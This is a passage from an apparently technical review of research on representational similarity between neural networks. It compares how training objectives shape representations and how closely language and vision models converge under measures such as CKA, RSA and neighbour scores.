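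Chance agreement can't explain much of the similarity. Each layer had 512 features, so with 100,000 independent tokens the typical correlation between unrelated directions would be about √(512/100,000) = 0.07. Using PWCCA also makes the result more convincing in one respect, because Ding and colleagues found that this score is very sensitive to random seeds. That sensitivity raises the seed baseline, yet the effect of the objective still stood out.

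The masked and translation models were closer to each other than to the next-token model. Voita and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a next-token model sees only the preceding words, while the other two see the whole sentence. Second, a next-token model uses the vector at each position to predict the following word, while the other two use it to reconstruct or translate the word at that position.

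They tested the second explanation by estimating how much information each layer's vectors contain about the word at their own position. In the next-token model, this information declined steadily with depth as the model formed its prediction of the next word. In the masked model, it first declined as the vectors gained information about the context, then recovered in the top two layers. The translation model lost much less of this information.

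In layers near the top, vectors at the same position in next-token and masked models partly represent different words. Huh and colleagues averaged the vectors over a whole caption, which should reduce this mismatch because the average covers nearly the same words in both models. The difference between next-token and masked models might therefore be smaller for whole captions than for single tokens.

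When researchers switch from masked to next-token prediction, they normally also prevent each position from seeing later words. Even this matched experiment therefore measures the combined effect of changing the objective and hiding later words. Training a masked model that sees only preceding words could separate the two effects, although that model would have less context.

More recent models would allow a better measurement. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces Ettin, five pairs of language models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has a masked model and a next-token model with the same training data, architecture and recipe, apart from the context each position can see. The developers also trained some models further with the other objective. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a masked model with 400 million parameters outperformed a next-token model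 with 1 billion parameters, even after the larger model had extra masked training. The reverse was true for text-generation tasks.

This suggests that the first objective has lasting effects, but task performance doesn't show how similar the representations are. CKA, RSA and neighbour scores for the five pairs would show whether the two objectives lead to more similar representations as models grow. The scores would need a ceiling from more runs with new seeds. Such scores still seem to be missing for matched masked and next-token models, so there is nothing to compare with the 0.16 between language and vision models.

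The correlation of about 0.08 in the first section can't fill this gap, because judging whether sentences are correct is a much narrower task than filling in words.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to restore a whole sequence of text from a corrupted version, instead of predicting one token after another. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 was trained to predict the next token, while LLaDA was trained by diffusion from the start. Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and was then trained by diffusion.

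The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at consecutive layers of the same model. In LLaDA, it stayed above 0.95 for roughly the first 13 layers and fell later. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and Dream's values closely followed Qwen2.5's.

The researchers then skipped layers that seemed to change little. LLaDA kept 94 percent of its score on a set of school mathematics problems when six of its 32 layers were skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42 percent when four of its 28 were skipped. The high cosines in LLaDA therefore indicate layers that the model can partly do without.

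Shuffling one model's inputs would leave its average cosine between layers unchanged, so these numbers do not measure alignment, or whether two models arrange the same inputs alike. Dream and Qwen2.5 could have identical profiles even if no input had any of the same neighbours in both models.

LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also come from different developers and differ in depth and training data, so we can't attribute the contrast between them to diffusion alone. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no pair matched in scale and trained from scratch. Dream is more informative because it shows that a model can keep its earlier organisation after its objective changes. But because Dream is descended from Qwen2.5, a high score between the two would be poor evidence of convergence.

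### How much of the gap comes from the objective

Most of these studies plot their scores without stating the numbers, so where a number is missing, the table gives only the direction of the result. None of the scores is calibrated, though RSA already has a chance level of zero.

| Models compared | Score and settings | Same objective, new seed | Different objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE and spectral networks (Shi and colleagues) | Neighbours, k = 10, n = 2,048, final vectors | 0.72 and 0.64 | 0.31 |
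| SimCLR and supervised networks (Grigg and colleagues) | Linear CKA, CIFAR-10, all pairs of layers | In a chart | High in the middle, lower at the end |
| SimCLR and supervised networks (Bansal and colleagues) | CKA, CIFAR-10 | Higher | Lower |
| Next-token, masked and translation models (Voita and colleagues) | PWCCA, over 100,000 tokens, same layer in both | Much closer | Much further apart |
| 78 vision models (Huh and colleagues) | Neighbours, k = 10, n = 1,000 | No such pairs | Higher among strong models |
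| 64 vision models (Ciernik and colleagues) | Linear CKA, n up to 10,000, one fixed layer | No such pairs | Depends on the test images |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 (Koepke and colleagues) | Spearman RSA, ImageNet photographs | No such pairs | 0.82, with similar objectives |

Only the first row allows a calculation. Its two ceilings average 0.68, and changing the objective lowers the score by 0.37 to 0.31, a little under half of the ceiling. Networks with different objectives therefore disagree on 69 percent of their neighbours. Two runs of one objective already disagree on 32 percent, so the change of objective accounts for slightly more than half of the total disagreement.

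Those 37 points include the effect of settings specific to each objective, such as the temperature in InfoNCE. They were also measured on small images and at one layer, so they may not hold for large models.

Adding an objective can also leave the score almost unchanged, as it did in the digit experiment in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. But all of those networks had to classify digits, and a score dominated by the ten digit categories may miss finer differences.

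Differences in data and training recipe can make large pretrained models less similar, even without a major change of objective. On ImageNet photographs, Koepke and colleagues found an RSA of about 0.95 between vision models of the same family, but 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which also learns from images alone. A score of 0.82 between two models with different objectives would therefore not be enough to attribute the whole difference to the objective.

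The effect of the objective may be easier to isolate in language models. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models descriptions of the same photographs and computed RSA separately within each ImageNet category. The models came from different families but still scored between 0.94 and 0.98. If a masked model scored far below that range on the same descriptions, the cause would more likely be its objective, together with the context that each token can see, than ordinary differences between model families.

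## Measured values between language models and vision models

Language models given the same descriptions agree almost completely, and good vision models given the same photographs agree well. The scores between language models and vision models are much lower. To interpret them, we need to know whether they have kept rising since Huh and colleagues reported 0.16, and how close they come to the scores between models of the same kind.

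### Has the rise continued?

Koepke and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, using the same Wikipedia pairs and ten neighbours. Nineteen of the models came from the set that Huh and colleagues had used, which went up to Llama-3-70B. The other 36 were mostly newer and included Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each of six benchmarks, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's neighbour score from its benchmark result. They fitted the line to the 19 older models and then used it to predict the scores of the other 36. They measured its success as

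R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

where aᵢ is a model's actual neighbour score, âᵢ is the prediction and ā is the average score of the models being predicted.

| Benchmark | Subject | R², 19 older models | R², 36 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
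| LogiQA2 | Logic | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

An R² of 1 means every prediction is exactly right, an R² of 0 means the line does no better than guessing the average score for every model, and a negative R² means it does worse. For GSM8K, the line's squared errors were 2.75 times as large as those from guessing the average.

R² can be negative even when the score is still rising. Suppose three new models score 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15, and the line predicts 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17. R² is then −5, although the better models still score higher. The plots give stronger evidence that the score has levelled off, because models that beat Llama-3-70B on the reasoning benchmarks don't match DINOv2 any more closely than Llama-3-70B does.

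The earlier linear trend remains partly valid on HellaSwag and Wikitext. Koepke and colleagues give these benchmarks less weight because recent models are approaching the top of the scale. But Huh and colleagues based their main trend on how well models predict text, so their finding still partly holds by the measure they used. They also found a curved relationship with GSM8K, so a straight line is a poor test for that benchmark.

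The partial success is limited to the neighbour score. With calibrated RSA, R² for the newer models was negative on all six benchmarks, including HellaSwag (−0.26) and Wikitext (−0.07). R² was also negative with calibrated CKA, but CKA had shown little trend among the older models for the newer ones to continue.

Many of the newer models had been trained further to follow instructions or to reason, which might have moved their representations away from those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues therefore tested 25 recent models without such training and 20 with it. R² was negative for both groups on every benchmark, so further training can't fully explain the mismatch. The further-trained models had a lower R² on every benchmark, but R² also depends on how widely the scores in a group are spread, so the lower values don't establish that further training made the mismatch worse.

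Koepke and colleagues also kept the vision model fixed while varying the language model. If DINOv2 captures only some of what a caption describes, that could limit the score however good the language model is. Huh and colleagues had found that better vision models also align more closely, so a full test would improve both models together. The score levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes it less likely that the vision model was too small. But all four sizes share a training recipe, and a different kind of vision model might have a different limit.

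Herbst and colleagues suspected the captions. In the Wikipedia collection, the two most frequent captions are "coat of arms" and "Town hall", which say little about a particular picture. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on several datasets and correlated the neighbour score with MMLU accuracy:

| Pictures and captions | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short machine-written captions | 0.26 | 0.25 |
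| Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, long captions written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, captions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The correlation stayed fairly strong when a language model shortened the DOCCI captions, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. With ARC in place of MMLU, the correlation on the full DOCCI captions was 0.73. With GSM8K, the correlation was not significant. Herbst and colleagues suggest that arithmetic draws less on the kind of knowledge that pictures and text share.

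These results contradict those of Koepke and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The correlations cover all 21 models, from the old BLOOMZ family to recent ones, and a score that rises and then levels off still produces a positive correlation. Nobody has yet fitted a line to older models on DOCCI and checked whether the newer ones follow it. Good captions make the link between capability and alignment clearer, but it is uncertain whether the score is still rising among the best models.

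Scores on the Wikipedia pairs have hardly changed. Balestriero and LeCun measured 0.151 for Llama-3-70B and 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B against a mid-sized DINOv2. The Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 0.125 and 0.118, which suggests that even much larger models score only slightly higher.

All of this agreement seems to come from training. Balestriero and LeCun found that, on 1,000 Flickr photographs, an untrained text model shared 0.010 of its neighbours with a trained image model, exactly the chance level.

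### How close the score is to its ceiling

Even two models of the same kind don't reach a neighbour score of 1. On the Wikipedia pairs, Herbst and colleagues found a maximum of 0.538 between two vision models and about 0.5 between two language models. DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reached 0.143, which is 27 percent of the vision maximum. The score rises slowly with model size. If it kept rising with each doubling as it did between the smaller Qwen2.5 models and the largest, reaching 0.5 would take more than thirty further doublings, though this extrapolation rests on very few models.

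Herbst and colleagues also measured models that developers had trained to match pictures with text:

| Models | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (trained on pairs) | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP (trained on pairs) | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding (trained on pairs) | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |
| Separately trained vision and language models | 0.143 | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
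| Two models of the same kind | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

On COCO and DOCCI, the best separately trained pairs scored higher than CLIP, which is the strongest evidence for convergence in the table. It also shows that a score of 0.3 can accompany a useful match between pictures and text, since CLIP is good at finding the right picture for a caption.

The comparison favours the separately trained pairs in two ways. Their language models were large and had received extra training to produce good vectors for whole texts. The Wikipedia figure of 0.143 comes from an ordinary language model, so better captions explain only part of the rise from 0.143 to 0.3. CLIP's text model also accepts only 77 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to split the long DOCCI captions and average the parts. COCO captions are short enough not to need splitting.

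Koepke and colleagues used other scores to measure how far the agreement between language and vision models falls below the ceiling, which is the agreement between vision models. They had Gemini describe ImageNet photographs at lengths from one sentence to over 1,000 words, gave the descriptions to 12 language models and compared those models with DINOv2. For RSA, the ceiling is the 0.95 within a family and 0.82 across families mentioned earlier.

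| Score | Vision-language score as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each category | 77–85% |

With 500-word captions, the RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.55, which is 58 percent of the 0.95 ceiling but 67 percent of the 0.82 ceiling. The lower ceiling is fairer because a language model and a vision model have even less in common than two families of vision models.

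Koepke and colleagues conclude that language and vision models share broad categories but differ in the detail, so it is surprising that their RSA comes closer to its ceiling within categories than overall. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so in a balanced sample fewer than one in a thousand pairs of photographs come from the same category. The low overall RSA must therefore come mostly from pairs in different categories.

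When the researchers averaged the photographs in each category and compared only the averages, RSA rose to 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So the relationships between categories are largely similar across the models. The models differ more in how individual photographs depart from their category's average, which also affects distances to photographs in other categories.

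### Why CKA and RSA give such different answers

Language and vision models look nearly aligned by CKA but about half aligned by RSA. To find out why the scores differ, Koepke and colleagues took 5,000 photographs with 500-word captions and calculated the principal directions, or eigenmodes, of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B. They computed RSA using only the largest few directions in each model, then repeated this with more directions added.

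RSA was highest, at 0.75, with just three directions in each model. It fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. The loss was specific to the vision-language pair and to RSA:

| Comparison | Fall from the peak to all directions |
|---|---|
| Vision and language, RSA | 0.20 |
| Vision and language, CKA | 0.01 |
| Two vision models, RSA | 0.02 |
| Two language models, RSA | 0.003 |

The three directions with the most variance account for 27 percent of the variance in one model and 31 percent in the other, but 80 percent of the weight in CKA, so agreement on them is almost enough for a high CKA. Spearman RSA depends on the order of all the pairwise distances. Most of these distances are similar, so which of two is larger often depends on the many directions with little variance.

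The stronger evidence that the small directions aren't just noise comes from comparing models trained on the same kind of data. Adding these directions lowers the agreement between vision and language models, but barely lowers it between two vision models. Random directions would lower both. Vision models share this detail with each other, and language models share theirs, but the two kinds of detail don't match well. Koepke and colleagues argue that the directions aren't noise because each model's truncated version matches its full version better as they add directions, but this would happen even with noise, since the truncated version becomes the full one.

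The pattern holds for all 12 language models. Agreement peaked at three directions in 23 of the 24 tests, half of which used single photographs and half category averages. For single photographs, RSA then fell by 0.10 to 0.25.

The models share more than the three largest directions, even though adding all the smaller ones lowers RSA. Herbst and colleagues reduced representations of the Wikipedia pairs in a similar way and counted neighbours. The score held up with about 100 directions but collapsed under much stronger compression. Three directions can separate broad groups, such as animals from buildings, but finding the right ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures takes many more.

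### Does missing information explain the gap?

Huh and colleagues expected a limit of this kind. Their proof of convergence assumes that every kind of data contains all the information about the underlying events, but language may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". When this assumption fails, they expect alignment to rise only as far as the shared information and the models' capacity allow. A low score is therefore compatible with their hypothesis only if the shared information is the limit.

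One test is to make captions more informative. Huh and colleagues shortened detailed captions to various lengths and found that longer ones produced higher scores. Koepke and colleagues tested a wider range of lengths and found that scores stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words. With new captions for the Wikipedia pictures, RSA between vision and language models also rose with length, from 0.48 to 0.64, and then levelled off, while RSA between language models was at least 0.92 at every length. With the original Wikipedia captions, even two language models from different families had an RSA of only 0.75, so poor captions account for some of the low scores.

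The plateau suggests that a lack of words is not the main problem, but information could still be missing. The researchers average a language model's vectors over the whole text, so a detail mentioned once in 1,000 words may have almost no effect on the average. The longest descriptions might also add little that distinguishes one picture from another.

Models can score above 0.15 on the original captions, even if those captions lack some information. Qwen3-VL-Embedding reached 0.218 on them, and the text model that Balestriero and LeCun trained on several descriptions of each scene reached 0.184 with DINOv2.

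However, these models' training data included visual information, which helped their scores. Qwen3-VL-Embedding learned from pictures and text together. An image captioner wrote most of the descriptions used to train Balestriero and LeCun's model, so the text carried some information from a vision system. In a smaller experiment, replacing those descriptions with the original web text and a paraphrase lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Also, one of the large model's four training runs reached only 0.121.

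Another possibility is that language models represent too much that a picture can't contain, such as the wording of a caption. Balestriero and LeCun tested this on photographs with five captions each. A representation that depended only on the scene would give all five captions the same vector and score 1. Measured over the 32 largest directions, a next-token model scored 0.61 and the model trained on several descriptions of each scene scored 0.80. The two models were the same size and learned from the same captions, so the difference came from how they were trained. This supports the view that part of the gap comes from next-token prediction itself, although the test used small models.

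Uneven pairing of pictures and captions also lowers the neighbour score, as described earlier, but Koepke and colleagues found that it barely affects CKA and RSA:

| Score | From 1 to 12 pictures per caption | From 1 to 11 captions per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, k = 10 | fell from 0.119 to 0.012 | fell from 0.110 to 0.008 |
| CKA | stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 | stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 |
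| RSA | stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 | stayed between 0.37 and 0.40 |

The neighbour score also fell on real Wikipedia data with up to five captions per picture or five pictures per caption. About a quarter of the pictures in the full collection have more than one caption. But the score of 0.16 came from 1,024 pairs that match each picture with one caption, so this effect can't explain why that score is low.

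### The case for convergence

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, call the evidence that models converge "already overwhelming" and try to explain what they converge on. They propose that every object has a small set of attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is a tourist attraction and a piece of transport infrastructure. Each model has a direction for every attribute and represents an object as a weighted sum of its attributes' directions, plus noise. The attributes are the same for all models, but the weights and directions depend on the architecture and training.

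They prove that the number of attributes two objects share largely determines whether the two are close, provided the noise is small, the directions are nearly perpendicular and the weights stay within limits. Strong models would then have similar neighbourhoods even if their distances differed. In support, they extracted sparse features from several models and found that these were often more similar across pictures and text than the original representations were. Representations from language models and text-embedding models were also more similar for common words than for rare ones, as expected if more training data reduces the noise.

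The limits on the weights matter because two models can detect the same attributes and still rank objects differently by similarity. Suppose an object has four attributes and model A gives each a weight of 0.5. A second object that shares three of them has a similarity of 0.75 to the first, and a third object that shares only the remaining one has a similarity of 0.25. Model B gives the same attributes weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the third object shares the attribute weighted 0.8, its similarity is 0.64 and the second object's is 0.36, so the order is reversed. Training objectives could change the weights in this way, so models might detect the same attributes in a picture and still have a low neighbour score.

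If convergence means that separately trained models share far more than chance would produce, the evidence for it is overwhelming. But the papers that Bangachev and colleagues cite don't show that the models have nearly the same representation. Gröger and colleagues, who wrote one of those papers, limit their claim to local neighbourhoods.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) provide more direct support in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, which compares how models use their representations. For each word, they found the direction within a layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for category names in image classifiers. They then fitted a single rotation from one model to another on some of the words and tested it on words they had left out.

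The rotation worked even between language models and 19 ImageNet classifiers that had never received text. When Murphy and Brostow rotated a language model's direction for an object into a classifier and added it to the activations, the score for that object rose more than the scores for almost all other categories. The rotation also worked from a classifier to a language model. In another test, they added the difference between a text-only model's directions for "elephant" and "dog" to a vision-language model's representation of a dog photograph. The vision-language model then answered that the picture showed an elephant.

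A similarity score can't provide this kind of evidence, because it doesn't test whether a shared direction affects what a model does. The results also make it hard to dismiss the agreement as a by-product of how researchers count neighbours. But a rotated direction succeeds if it favours the right category over the others, even if it doesn't closely match the classifier's own direction. The experiment also uses one direction per word or category, so it can't show whether the models arrange two photographs of the same breed of dog in the same way.

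## What score would count as a shared representation

The score of 0.16 between language models and vision models is about sixteen times the chance level, but only about a third of the score between two good vision models. Whether it counts as a shared representation depends on the standard. Researchers have used five: a score above chance, a score as high as that between two training runs of one model, agreement at every level of detail, agreement on what later processing can read out, and a list of separate criteria.

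### Above chance

The weakest standard is only that the true pairing of inputs scores higher than shuffled pairings. This standard doesn't require choosing a minimum score, and the calibration procedure of Gröger and colleagues works for any similarity measure.

Two models that pass have related representations, which is a much weaker finding than having the same one. The ratio of a score to chance is also a poor guide to how much two models share. When Koepke and colleagues went from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the neighbour score rose from 14 to 12,000 times chance. The models agreed on far fewer neighbours, but the ratio rose because the chance level fell even faster.

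Some systems score above chance without having learned anything relevant. The chance level of RSA is zero, but in the vowel study by Khaous and Wisniewski, speech networks with random weights had a median RSA score of 0.50 when compared with the known arrangement of vowels, and a model trained only on images scored 0.33.

### As close as two training runs

Two runs of the same training recipe differ only by chance, so it seems unfair to require a higher similarity score from models with different objectives than those two runs reach. Neuroscientists use a similar idea, the noise ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect model could reach given the limits of the data.

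Brain recordings vary even when an animal sees the same picture twice. Researchers estimate this variation by repeating each picture and correlating one half of the repetitions with the other, which gives the reliability of the recording. If two sets of measurements have reliabilities r_A and r_B, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_A · r_B)

A perfect model with no noise of its own would reach a correlation of only 0.8 with a recording whose reliability is 0.64, because the highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.8 corrects for the noise. An AI model normally computes the same activations every time it receives the same input, so for two AI models this ceiling is 1 and doesn't help us interpret their score.

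A more useful ceiling comes from comparing individuals. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should count as brain-like if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. For internal representations, their test works as follows:

1. Choose a similarity measure and compute the distance between every two animals, corrected for noise.
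2. Compute the distance between the model and each animal.
3. Test whether the two sets of distances could come from the same distribution.
4. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and its distances to the animals are not systematically larger than the distances between animals.

Models reach about 90 percent of the consistency between animals in a region of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects, but even the best models fall far short of the consistency between animals in a part of the frontal cortex.

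The same design would work for training objectives, with training runs in place of animals. Its weakness is that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. Three animals give only three distances between animals and three between the model and the animals, and a two-sided rank test on six numbers can't give a p-value below 0.10. The same limit applies if a researcher trains three runs with each of two objectives and tests whether runs with the same objective are closer to each other, because six runs can be divided into two equal groups in only ten ways. Four runs per objective allow 35 divisions, which lowers the minimum p-value to 0.03. With hundreds of runs, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. It's better to decide in advance how far below the ceiling a score may fall and still count as a shared representation.

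Feather and colleagues answer the charge of leniency by saying that the dataset is at fault and that researchers should collect more data when too many models pass. More data is easier to collect from AI models than from monkeys, although training a large language model again is expensive.

If the standard is the similarity between two runs with the same objective, it is easy to meet when those runs differ a great deal. In the linear autoencoders that Shi and colleagues trained, no two runs without added constraints reached a CKA of 0.99, while runs with weight decay almost always did. Adding weight decay could therefore change whether two objectives count as sharing a representation, just by raising the score they have to match.

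A model can also score above the ceiling, which is the score between runs. Suppose a part common to all runs makes up 64 percent of each run's variance and random variation specific to that run makes up the other 36 percent, so that any two runs have a correlation of 0.64. A model with only the common part would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with every run, higher than the correlation between runs. Feather and colleagues mention this possibility for brains, where a model might resemble the average brain more than any individual brain does. A study should therefore report both the score between runs and the score between objectives, not only their ratio.

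A language model and a vision model have no common training recipe that could be repeated to get a reference score. The nearest substitute is the score between two language models or two vision models, but the result depends on which two are compared.

### Agreement at every level of detail

Koepke and colleagues argue that full convergence would require agreement on fine detail as well as on broad categories, because identical representations have the same neighbours however many inputs one compares. This standard avoids depending on an arbitrary neighbourhood size, and it fits how people use the hypothesis. Someone who wants to train on text instead of pictures needs the text model to capture more than the difference between cars and animals.

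But hardly any two systems would meet this standard if it were taken literally. Suppose two models arrange inputs along a line of length 1, and each input's position differs between the models by a random error of about 0.001. With 100 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours lie within about 0.05 of it, so the errors rarely change which inputs those are. With a million inputs, they lie within about 0.000005, and the errors change almost all of them. Even two sizes of DINOv2 gave the same single nearest neighbour less than half the time.

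Differences between networks need not be random from one input to the next, however. Shi and colleagues conjecture that, as inputs are added and k stays fixed, the neighbour score approaches one of three kinds of limit:

- 1, if the models' distances agree up to a rescaling that can vary from place to place
- a value between 0 and 1, if the models differ in other ways but both change smoothly with the input
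- 0, if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together

They have not proved this, but the measurements fit it fairly well. As the number of inputs grew, the score between language and vision models fell steeply, while the score between language models that differed only in random seed hardly fell. A workable version of the standard would require the score to fall no faster than it does between comparable models as inputs are added. The language-vision pairs measured so far do not pass that test, though language models that differ only in seed can.

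### What later processing can read out

A representation matters because something uses it, such as the next layer of the network or a classifier trained on top. Two representations could then count as the same if the same simple readers get the same results from both. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that CKA already measures a form of this:

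1. Choose a target, which is a number for each input, such as 1 for cats and −1 for cars. Call the list of targets z.
2. For each model, find the weighted sum of features that best matches the target, with a penalty on large weights. This is the model's readout. If K and L are the centred Gram matrices of models A and B, the readouts are proportional to Kz and Lz.
3. Take the inner product of the two readouts, which is large when they agree.
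4. Average this over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated between inputs. Dividing by the corresponding averages for each model with itself gives CKA.

A CKA of 0.9 therefore means that the readouts agree closely on average but can still disagree on a particular target. In the example of the four pictures of cats and cars, both models place the black cat and the white car at opposite ends of the line, so the readouts agree on a target that separates those two pictures. They disagree on a target that separates the white cat from the black car, because the two models place these pictures in opposite orders.

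Harvey and colleagues show that the best and worst agreement on any target of length 1 are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2. Here they are 100 and −36, while the best possible agreement of either model with itself is 289. The other eigenvalues are zero, so the CKA is (100 − 36)/289, or 0.22.

The guarantee applies only to linear readers and to the inputs in the test set. It also assumes a penalty on large weights, which makes the readers rely on high-variance directions. A different penalty turns the same calculation into canonical correlation analysis, which gives low-variance directions as much influence as high-variance ones. The least realistic assumption is that labels are uncorrelated between inputs. Such labels are essentially random, whereas in most real tasks similar inputs tend to have similar labels.

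Procrustes similarity gives a stronger guarantee. Scale both Gram matrices so that their diagonals sum to 1. Let P be the distance that remains between the scaled representations after the best rotation, which is at most √2, and let d be the typical difference between the two readouts. Then

P⁴/R ≤ d² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

where R is the effective dimension of the difference between the scaled Gram matrices, and is at least 2. If P is small, d has to be small too. The reverse holds only when R is low. If d is 0.05, P can be at most 0.27 when R is 2, but it can be as high as 1 when R is 400. So similar readouts do not guarantee a similar geometry.

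A high score can guarantee little about a specific target, as Cloos and colleagues showed by adjusting random data to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains. In one set of recordings, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even with CKA near 1, classifiers trained on the adjusted data were less accurate at identifying which of the two mattered on a given trial than classifiers trained on the recordings. The same happened with linear regression scores, and for some settings it happened even when the researchers penalised large weights and tested the regression on conditions it had not been fitted to.

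This happens because adjusting the data to raise CKA reproduces the largest directions first, and the task information can lie in a small one. The results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns an average over random targets, but they show why that average is a poor guarantee for any one task. Researchers built these data to raise the score, and trained models may rarely fail in this way. Still, showing that two models support the same uses requires testing them directly on those uses, whatever their CKA.

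Neither result covers the neighbour score, so the figure of 0.16 has no comparable guarantee about linear readouts.

### A list of criteria

Shi and colleagues propose describing what two models share by the set of criteria they meet, instead of using a single threshold. A criterion has four parts: the relation to compare (such as neighbours or distances), a measure of mismatch, a tolerance, and a protocol that fixes the layers, preprocessing and calibration. For a training recipe, they ask how often independent runs meet the criterion. They call agreement reliable if they can be 95 percent confident that more than 90 percent of pairs meet it. With 48 pairs, that allows at most one failure.

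A list of the criteria met can describe results that would look contradictory as a single verdict. The linear autoencoders without added constraints never reached a CKA of 0.99, but with enough training data they reliably met a criterion that compares only which input directions the representation covers, regardless of how much it stretches them.

The drawback is that nothing in a list shows which entries matter, and one could always add more. Every tolerance is also a choice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tolerance of 0.01 on CKA did not come from their theorem. In one of the experiments, the runs averaged about 0.85, so many of them would have passed with a tolerance of 0.2. Researchers can at least choose criteria that suit the claim and fix them before seeing the scores, as Shi and colleagues did for many of their tests.

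Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice between a loose and a strict standard of agreement may matter less than it seems. They consider two networks that solve the same hard task, where an invertible linear map turns one network's representation into the other's at two adjacent layers. Because each neuron applies a nonlinear function, such a map can work at both layers only if it matches individual neurons that the task uses, so loose agreement implies strict agreement. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, linear agreement at the final layer implies linear agreement at the earlier ones.

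The share of neurons that the theorem guarantees will match is the number the task requires divided by the number in the layer. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and the task requires 400, only about 10 percent have to match. The guarantee is strong when a network has no spare neurons and gets weaker the more it has. The theorem also assumes a nearly perfect linear match between networks that do the same task on the same inputs. A language model given captions and a vision model given photographs are far from meeting those conditions.

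### Whether one standard is the right one

All of these standards treat some differences between representations as irrelevant. One could try to avoid the choice by asking only whether two representations contain the same information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity this way. If X is the input and Z₁ and Z₂ are the representations, the condition is

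I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

which means that anyone who knows one representation learns nothing more about the input from the other.

By this definition, the two models of the four pictures have the same representation, because each gives every picture its own position and a lookup table can turn one model's positions into the other's. Yet their CKA is below the chance level and their RSA is negative. An untrained network that gives every input a different vector would also count as sharing a representation with a trained one. The definition is precise, but it ignores how the information is organised, which is the main subject of the debate about convergence.

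*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* seems to offer a way to decide which arrangement is correct, since an independent reality could determine it. *Reality and Practice*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML (2026), accepts the evidence of convergence but rejects this interpretation. The mathematics of the hypothesis only compares tables of similarities, and the end point it predicts is a statistic about which things occur together in the data, so neither requires an ideal object behind the data.

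The paper draws instead on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the members of a category such as "game" have overlapping resemblances rather than one shared essence. On this view, pictures and text are connected because people take photographs, describe things and act in the same physical world. Models converge on the relations found in these activities, and because the activities change, any measurement reflects only the time when it was made.

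If this is right, "the same representation" means "the same relations between inputs", and researchers still have to specify which relations must match and how precisely. The idealised models in the Platonic hypothesis agree on all distances, so a defender could argue that the hypothesis already specifies the relations. But those distances depend on how often things occur together, so a collection of holiday photographs and a collection of medical scans would produce different distances.

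Landau and Keren want a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, because otherwise spurious correlations could be mistaken for shared content. They suggest looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks, which favours the readout standard over a purely geometric one.

Even after we choose which relations to compare, the amount of agreement has no natural unit. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has "no ground-truth scale". Calibration fixes the zero point and a perfect score, but not the values in between. For representations with one feature, CKA is the square of Procrustes similarity, so a CKA of 0.5 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.71 describe the same agreement. Shuffling gives both the same p-value, because squaring positive scores doesn't change their order. But the CKA score is halfway to a perfect match, while the Procrustes score is more than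 two thirds of the way, so "the models share half of their representation" has no meaning without a named scale.

Reference points can make a scale easier to read. Khaous and Wisniewski measured each effect in their vowel study against the distance between untrained networks and a perfect score:

| Compared with the known arrangement of vowels | Median RSA | Position between untrained (0%) and perfect (100%) |
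|---|---|---|
| The arrangement itself | 1.00 | 100% |
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.90 | 80% |
| Simple spectral features | 0.85 | 71% |
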